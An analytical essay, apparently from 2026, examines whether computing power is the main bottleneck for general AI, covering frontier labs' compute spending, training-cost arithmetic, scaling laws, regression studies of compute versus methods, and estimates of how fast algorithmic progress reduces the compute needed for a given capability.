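# Is Compute the Bottleneck for General AI? Scarce Computation, the Race for It, and Cheap Copies

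## What compute is and what it would mean for it to be scarce

Compute is the AI industry's word for computation, the arithmetic that chips perform to build and run AI models, and, more loosely, for the chips themselves. It is now one of the industry's largest costs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.7 billion on staff, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million on compute, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

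Bills of that size suggest that compute sets the pace of progress towards general AI, which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Yet some developers build good models for a tiny fraction of the money. Whether these facts conflict depends partly on what the money buys and partly on what "scarce" means.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that take in text (often images too) and produce more text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce the next token, a computer turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the parameters through many multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers with decimal points is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

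FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can run at about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s in the number format most common in training. Analysts often give capacity in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. One example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 1.04 trillion parameters in total. Most of these are in blocks called experts. Each layer that has experts has 384 of them, and a small routing component sends each token to eight. Including the parts that every token passes through, the model uses 32.6 billion parameters for each token. The arithmetic per token depends mainly on these active parameters, while the total determines how much memory the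 model takes up. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, has about a third fewer parameters in total (671 billion) but more active ones (37 billion).

Training sets the parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Post-training then turns the model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and also apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

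Inference means running a trained model with its parameters fixed. Companies use it to answer customers' questions, but they also run a good deal of inference while developing models. Every attempt at a task in reinforcement learning is inference. Generating synthetic data with a model also takes inference. For example, the Kimi Team used a language model to rewrite reference texts in varied styles because good human-written text was running short.

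### Where a developer's compute goes

A developer can use compute for a final training run, for experiments or for serving. The final training run, including post-training, produces the model released to the public. Experiments cover the rest of the research, including trial runs, failed runs, data generation and models that are never released. Serving is inference for users.

The Kimi K2 report describes several experiments. Before the main run, the team trained a smaller model with 9 billion active parameters and saw some of its internal values rise above 1,000, a warning that training might become unstable. They developed a fix and used it on the large model. They also had to decide how many attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the model should have. In small test models, doubling the heads reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2%. It would also have increased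 the computation needed for inference on very long texts by 83%, so they kept the lower number. A small amount of compute spent on experiments saved a lot of compute in serving the model, which is one reason a developer's compute budget is hard to estimate from outside.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). These figures don't show how much of the research spending went to final training runs.

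### What one training run costs

A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. The rule leaves out the operations needed to compare tokens with one another, which increase with the length of the text.

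Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and used 15.5 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the rule gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The test models for the attention heads each used at most 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of that.

We can estimate the cost of this work by assuming it ran on H100s. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so we assume they reach 35% of their top speed, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The run would then take about 2.4 million chip-hours and, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, cost roughly $5 million.

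The 35% utilisation and $2 an hour are round assumptions, and Moonshot trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But the estimate is not very sensitive to these two figures. At 25% utilisation and $3 an hour, the cost is about $10 million.

Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter was $9.9 billion, about 2,000 times the $5 million for the Kimi K2 run. At $2 an hour per H100, Anthropic's bill would rent about 2.2 million of them day and night for three months, while the Kimi K2 run would have needed about 1,100 over the same period.

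Some of the gap is easy to explain. The $5 million covers only pre-training, not post-training, experiments, salaries or data, while Anthropic's bill also includes serving customers. The two figures are also more than a year apart, and the compute used to build leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But serving customers cannot be the main explanation. If it took less than a third of Anthropic's first-half bill, the company spent about $6 billion on other things in those six months, enough for more than a thousand runs like Kimi K2's.

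And the cheap run produced a good model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of general capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model scores higher on the ECI by doing better on harder tests. Epoch AI fits the scale using only test scores, without data on compute, and sets it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

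Epoch AI scored the first Kimi K2 at 140.6 and OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model available in the month Kimi K2 was released, at 147.5. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and the trend line passed Kimi K2's score in December 2024, seven months before its release. If about $5 million of pre-training can get a developer that close, it is not obvious what developers gain by spending billions more.

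### Three claims about scarcity

People who call compute scarce may mean that it is expensive, that it is the input that limits progress, or that it determines who leads. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and much of the argument about compute comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% the quarter before. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went to short-term contracts, which Anthropic reported cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. A company that pays extra for chips now wants more than its long-term contracts deliver, so the premium is evidence of a real shortage and not just of high demand. Anthropic gave the premium as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped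 in the third quarter*, though the company would have made a profit without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

Total spending on compute can rise even as its price falls. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the cost of a given amount of computation as plummeting while usage grew even faster, so spending rose and supply still fell short of demand. High spending also doesn't show that a shortage of compute is holding back research. Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute that quarter, and a firm in that position has reason to buy more chips whether or not they speed up its research.

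The claim that compute limits AI progress is about what would happen if a developer had more compute or more of something else. Compute is the limiting input if doubling a developer's chips, with the same staff and ideas, would make its models improve much faster, while doubling its staff, with the same chips, would make little difference. In Epoch AI's view, the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale", since models trained with more compute, power and data have consistently performed better. That is good evidence that compute matters, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have produced the same progress, because developers also hired more researchers and found better methods over the same years.

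Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research needs both researchers to supply ideas and compute to test them. If so, each input can limit progress to some degree, and that degree can change as one grows faster than the other. Compute can also be scarcer for some uses than for others. A developer may have plenty of chips for its next final training run and still make its researchers queue for experiments, or limit its customers' usage.

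To judge whether compute decides who leads, we need to compare how much each rival has. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has told investors it has far more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company was spending "somewhat less" than some competitors. Four months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on the ECI, compared with 161.7 for OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro. The margins of error are about three points either way, so the two models were effectively tied.

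So an advantage in compute did not bring a clear lead in this case, though the case involves only two very rich companies and doesn't show what a tenfold or hundredfold difference would do. Having chips is not enough by itself. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, and organisations that were not at the front owned or used the rest.

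Conversely, compute might limit how fast the whole field moves without deciding who leads, if followers can copy the leaders' discoveries with little compute.

### What counts as general AI

General AI here means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that skilled people do, across fields, at about their standard. No ECI score marks when a system reaches that level. The index measures how well models do on the tests that go into it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ in that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so equal gaps in score need not be equal gaps in ability. A model that scores well can also do badly at work that no test covers.

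How much compute general AI needs depends on how one defines general AI. If the definition requires only that one such system exist, the compute that matters is for its final training run and the experiments that led up to it, and the compute needed to run it hardly matters.

Suppose instead that general AI has to be plentiful enough to do a large share of the world's work. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of the training figure, so Kimi K2 needs about 64 billion FLOP to write one token. A million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would do as much arithmetic in eleven days as all of pre-training. This would take more chip time than pre-training did, because chips usually run further below their top speed when they generate text than when they train. Under this definition, people could know how to build general AI and still lack the chips to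 use it widely.

A stricter definition would require the system to learn an unfamiliar job from as little experience as a person needs. If larger versions of present models can eventually do that, training compute again matters most. If it takes a new method, a bigger final training run with the old method would not help. The compute that mattered would be what researchers needed to find the new method, and the resulting system might need little compute to train.

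## How training compute turns into capability at the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Among the five largest models at any given time, training compute has risen roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Much of the increase came from using more and better chips, but Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year. Developers accepted the rising costs partly because they could predict, before starting a run, roughly how much better the model would be.

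### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute. The early ones predicted the model's error in guessing the next token. Researchers measure that error on text the model has not seen. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have an error of 0.69. At 0.6, the error would be 0.51.

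In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls as a power of training compute, C:

error = k × C⁻ᵇ

Here k and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line with a shallow downward slope of b. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains. Halving the error would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. Returns diminish steeply but at a steady rate, so a developer can fit the line on small, cheap runs and extend it to an expensive one.

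Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced compute with the two things it pays for, parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

error = F + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

F is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. A developer who enlarges only the model soon gains very little, because the data term doesn't shrink. Hoffmann's team thought the field had been making this mistake. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla was the better model, and Epoch AI later scored it at 111 on the ECI and Gopher at 104, though with wide margins of error.

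Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's recipe closely. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Kimi K2 was trained on nearly 500 per active parameter. A small model trained on many tokens takes more compute to train than a larger one of the same quality, but less to run.

### From prediction error to test scores

Lower error is useful only if the model gets better at something people want. Test scores can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat for models that fail nearly every question, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Statisticians straighten such a curve by converting each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2.

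Epoch AI has used these curves in reverse to estimate the training compute of models whose developers keep it secret. To test the method, it held out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen-2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, against a true figure of 3.0 × 10²⁴, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. Scores are therefore useful for estimating compute, but two models with equal scores can still differ several-fold in compute.

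### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the straightened curve to ask how much of recent progress came from compute and how much from better methods. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

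ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses and converted to log-odds. C is its training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and β₀ is a constant. The period term, δ, takes one of three values depending on when the model came out, and captures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term, ν, is the "secret sauce" of the title, a company's lasting edge over others with the same compute, perhaps from better data or engineering. The last term, ε, is the remaining variation specific to the individual model.

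The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This takes a model from a score of 50%, where the log-odds are 0, to 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁷⁹), or about 69%. A second tenfold increase takes it to 83%, and a third to 91%. A model at 10% would reach only 20% after the first. Because each tenfold increase adds the same amount, steady gains in log-odds need exponential growth in compute. At fivefold growth a year, compute alone adds about 0.55 a year.

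Dividing any of the other terms by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term is 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a model from late 2024 or early 2025 did as well as a model from 2022–23 with about 7.5 times the compute. By the same conversion, Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient.

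Mertens and colleagues examined what drove progress at the frontier by comparing the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By their figures, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, from 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. They divided the gain in score as follows.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
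|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own edge | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

The increase in compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The last term is negative because Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts for its compute, and GPT-4.5 did worse.

Their headline result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, comes from adding up the terms behind each top model's score and calculating compute's share, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Developers' own advantages explain 14%, shared methods explain about 7%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

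These results are compatible because they involve compute gaps of very different sizes. Even among models from one developer, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency matches one at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times as much compute. That efficiency gap can easily outweigh the tenfold difference in compute often found between two ordinary models, but not a 5,000-fold difference. Better methods have done much more to reduce the compute needed for modest scores than to raise the best scores.

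Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute, and that progress at the frontier may slow if compute grows more slowly.

### How well the result holds up

The 5,000-fold figure depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. The regression uses an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that works out at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the analyst Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips for about three months, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips for all purposes at the start of 2025. By those estimates, a run four times that size would have needed at least 800,000 chips to finish in the same time, more than the company had.

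A lower figure is more plausible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts GPT-4.5's training cost slightly below that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10²⁶, frontier compute rose about 400-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and its contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.0 of the 2.5. The penalty for GPT-4.5 as an individual model also mostly disappears, which suggests that some of its apparent inefficiency was an error in the compute estimate. (An Epoch AI list gives a still lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, but that one came from GPT-4.5's test scores, so using it to test whether compute explains scores would be circular.)

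To address this worry, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model in the final period is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributes 1.5 in log-odds, still twice as much as shared methods. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the rule gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. Epoch AI counts only the 37 billion active parameters and gets 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times less. With that figure and the rest of the fit unchanged, compute's contribution would drop to about 0.5, below the 0.7 from shared methods.

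Additional compute also seems to raise scores less for large models. Among major developers' models, the coefficient is 0.47 for the 61 larger ones and 1.10 for the 61 smaller ones. At 0.47, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to about 61%, rather than 69%. Converting the period term with this lower coefficient makes shared progress equivalent to about 50 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. Neither number is precise with so few models, but together they suggest that better methods matter more at the frontier than the headline result implies.

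The data capture little of the compute used in post-training. Of the 809 entries, 770 are versions of 211 base models, and a version with further training usually gets the token count of its base. Any benefit from the extra training is therefore counted as greater efficiency rather than more compute. The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues included these, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

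The regression also cannot fully separate compute from the other things developers improved over the same years. The developer term removes only a constant advantage, so if a company improved its methods while expanding its compute, the regression would attribute some of that improvement to compute.

Results are broadly similar on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute's share for the top models is 73% to 75%, and shared methods have the same effect as using 11 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times.

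It is reasonable to conclude that growth in compute was a major cause of frontier progress up to early 2025, and probably the largest. The 80% to 90% figure is much less certain, because a better estimate for one or two models would change it a lot.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

The regression ends just before GPT-5, its hardest case. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which is only about three times the estimate for GPT-4 and probably less than GPT-4.5 used. Yet Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, at 137.6. Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5 and used perhaps eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, scored 146.9.

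Epoch AI explains this through post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also cost much less, because post-training was such a small part of the total. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

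Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as a $202 million combination of pre-training and post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data, and the saving varies from test to test.

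Post-training was productive, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and means to apply it to GPT-4.5. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. The methods were new and needed many experiments, as well as tasks and data that take time to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. A smaller model was quicker to improve and would be cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much the lower serving cost mattered.

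A shortage of chips may also have contributed. Josh You told Transformer that spending about half of OpenAI's chips on one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for customers and experiments. On this account, OpenAI had good reasons to hold back even if a larger run would have produced a better model.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore evidence that the best model doesn't need the largest final training run, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress with fewer chips.

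Epoch AI also argued that the saving could not last. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months. Tripling it after that would roughly double total training compute, and later triplings would nearly triple the total as post-training came to account for most of it. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that growth in training compute would resume and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, though it said a lack of good data or training tasks might hinder this.

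### Faster progress after reasoning models

The benefits of the new methods show up in the rate of progress as well as in GPT-5. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best ECI score among non-reasoning models rose about 6 points a year, compared with the 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. There was also a one-off jump when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The new trend line was then nearly 5 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

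An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a similar change, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, but dated it to April 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale. Its method required the two trend lines to meet. If capability in fact jumped suddenly and then rose more steeply, that method would tend to put the turning point too early, so the April date is weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the speed-up.

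Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the speed-up on four measures and found strong evidence in three: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best, although some smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only a year of earlier results, so a change would have been hard to detect.

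The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Developers have focused reinforcement learning on this kind of work, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a clear right answer, which are a large part of what general AI would have to do.

The training compute of the best models cannot explain the change. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs grew much faster, but they did not always produce the best models. Meanwhile, developers used more compute for reinforcement learning, and reasoning models used extra inference compute to write out their steps on every question. These changes came within a few months of one another, and Epoch AI has not separated their effects. It does not estimate the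 training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because a model that thinks for longer can score higher without more training.

### The training compute of 2026 models

OpenAI appears to have resumed scaling up its training runs, as Epoch AI forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, which it said came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online.

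OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, but we can make a rough estimate. If 100,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, ran for three months at 35% of their top speed, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the estimate for GPT-5 and a little more than the estimate for Grok 4. A six-month run would double the total, and a less precise number format might too, by letting the chips work faster.

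OpenAI's training compute grew about 2.7-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra on the three-month estimate, and about 3.3-fold on the six-month estimate. Fivefold growth a year would have put Astra near 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. So growth has probably resumed, but not fast enough to make up the ground OpenAI lost with GPT-5. Even less is known about other developers. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from a year earlier.

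Developers could train larger models if they diverted enough compute from other work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that by December 2025 a single site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs in a month. In three months, the same site could perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP. You's forecast did not include a pre-training run that large until 2027.

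In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its base models' next-token error on computer code kept out of training. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased one, all measured before post-training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes it as evidence against the view, common after GPT-4.5, that pre-training had stopped producing gains. The chart does count against that view, but it plots error against dates, not training compute. Some of the improvement may have come from better data, such as a better proportion of code, and outsiders can't tell how much compute each gain required without FLOP figures.

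## How far better algorithms and data replace compute

Better methods and data let a developer do more with the same compute. The size of this gain matters most to a developer whose supply of chips stops growing. That developer can still make rapid progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, but almost none if it falls by only 10% a year.

### What software progress means

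On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models built with the same methods lie roughly on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute. Software progress is how far the line shifts each year. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI prefers "software" because the shift also includes gains from better training data.

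Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2024 could then be matched with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. A developer could use the smaller amount, or use the original amount to train a better model that would have needed 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

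All this assumes that the new line is parallel to the old one. If it is steeper, the saving is larger for big models than for small ones, so no single number describes it. Most estimates assume parallel lines because there is too little data to check.

### Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a score

Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Among major developers, it fell from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP between January 2023 and early 2025, a 50-fold drop, or about sixfold a year. When they included small developers, the drop was close to 8,000-fold.

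Both figures are far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods in the same data. Choosing the model trained with the least compute at each date also selects the most efficient developers and their most efficient models. Some of those models probably learned from the outputs of larger ones, and the total leaves out the compute used to train the larger models.

The result also depends heavily on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. Few models reach a very high score, so one inefficient early model can make the trend look absurdly fast.

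Language models have the same problem. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fraction of the training compute, and Epoch AI notes that this pair alone would imply progress of more than 200 million-fold a year (5¹²). More likely, Grok 4's training used compute inefficiently. Epoch AI's list of estimates includes a 2025 analysis by Scher that fitted trends at many capability levels. The median estimate was 16-fold a year, one level gave 30,000-fold, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

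Progress looks slower when measured by next-token error. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Test scores can improve faster because developers train models for the kinds of task that tests contain.

All these figures measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. They are a weaker guide to how much the best model would improve from better software alone.

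### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a version of Hoffmann's formula:

error = F + A/(N × q₁)ᵅ + B/(D × q₂)ᵝ

The new terms, q₁ and q₂, represent how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar date. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given error fell by a factor of about three each year, and by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The yearly figure became the standard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

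Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the ECI to get an estimate from test scores:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its software. They estimated k from families of Llama models. Meta had trained each family at several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family came mainly from compute. They calculated b for the leading models and measured how fast it rose. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

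The choice of Llama family makes a large difference:

| Models used to find k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

If compute does less to raise capability, software must account for more of the improvement. Including statistical error, the estimates of software progress range from none to 50-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to drop it.

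### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 equation treats all developers' methods in a given year as equally good. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

If developers with better methods use less data because they don't need more to release a leading model, models trained on little data will look surprisingly good. The fit will then understate the benefit of data and overstate how much of the improvement over the years came from software. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit will make the opposite errors.

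Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, give an exponent β of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in using data is inversely proportional to β, so it could be nine times too high. The factor of nine applies to the exponential growth rate, so if it held for the whole estimate, progress would fall from threefold a year to about 13% a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also simulated data in which the true rate was 45% a year. The standard approach estimated 16.5% when developers with better methods used more data and 93% when they used less, with a correlation of magnitude 0.5 in each case. The size of the bias depends on assumptions about how much developers differ,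 but the simulation shows that a fit that looks precise can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

### A best guess of tenfold a year

After reviewing these and other estimates in 2026, Epoch AI put software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. The guess includes post-training, for which developers publish almost no compute figures. Epoch AI also compared two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scored much higher on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, and the gain suggests progress of twofold to fivefold a year.

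*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) partly tests the faster estimates. For each level of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of open-weight models exceeded after post-training. Rapid software progress should raise that score over time. Between the first half of 2024 and early 2025, the score stayed nearly constant on four of six tests, but rose clearly in mathematics and somewhat in following instructions.

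The check is weaker than it looks because it compared neighbouring periods only months apart. If progress is tenfold a year, it is only 1.8-fold in three months, which would raise a score from 50% to about 55% under Mertens and colleagues' equation. New entries could also be old base models with further training, which would not benefit from recent progress in pre-training. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that software improves equally fast for every kind of task.

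Estimates that efficiency improves several-fold a year remain plausible because different methods produce them. But a tenfold improvement every year for six years would mean a million-fold gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI doubts that the differences in their designs could account for a gain that large.

### Innovations that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with different methods, which avoids the problem of developers choosing their own compute.

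They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. The components included methods for encoding word order, keeping internal values stable and adjusting parameters during training. For each change, they compared the compute needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

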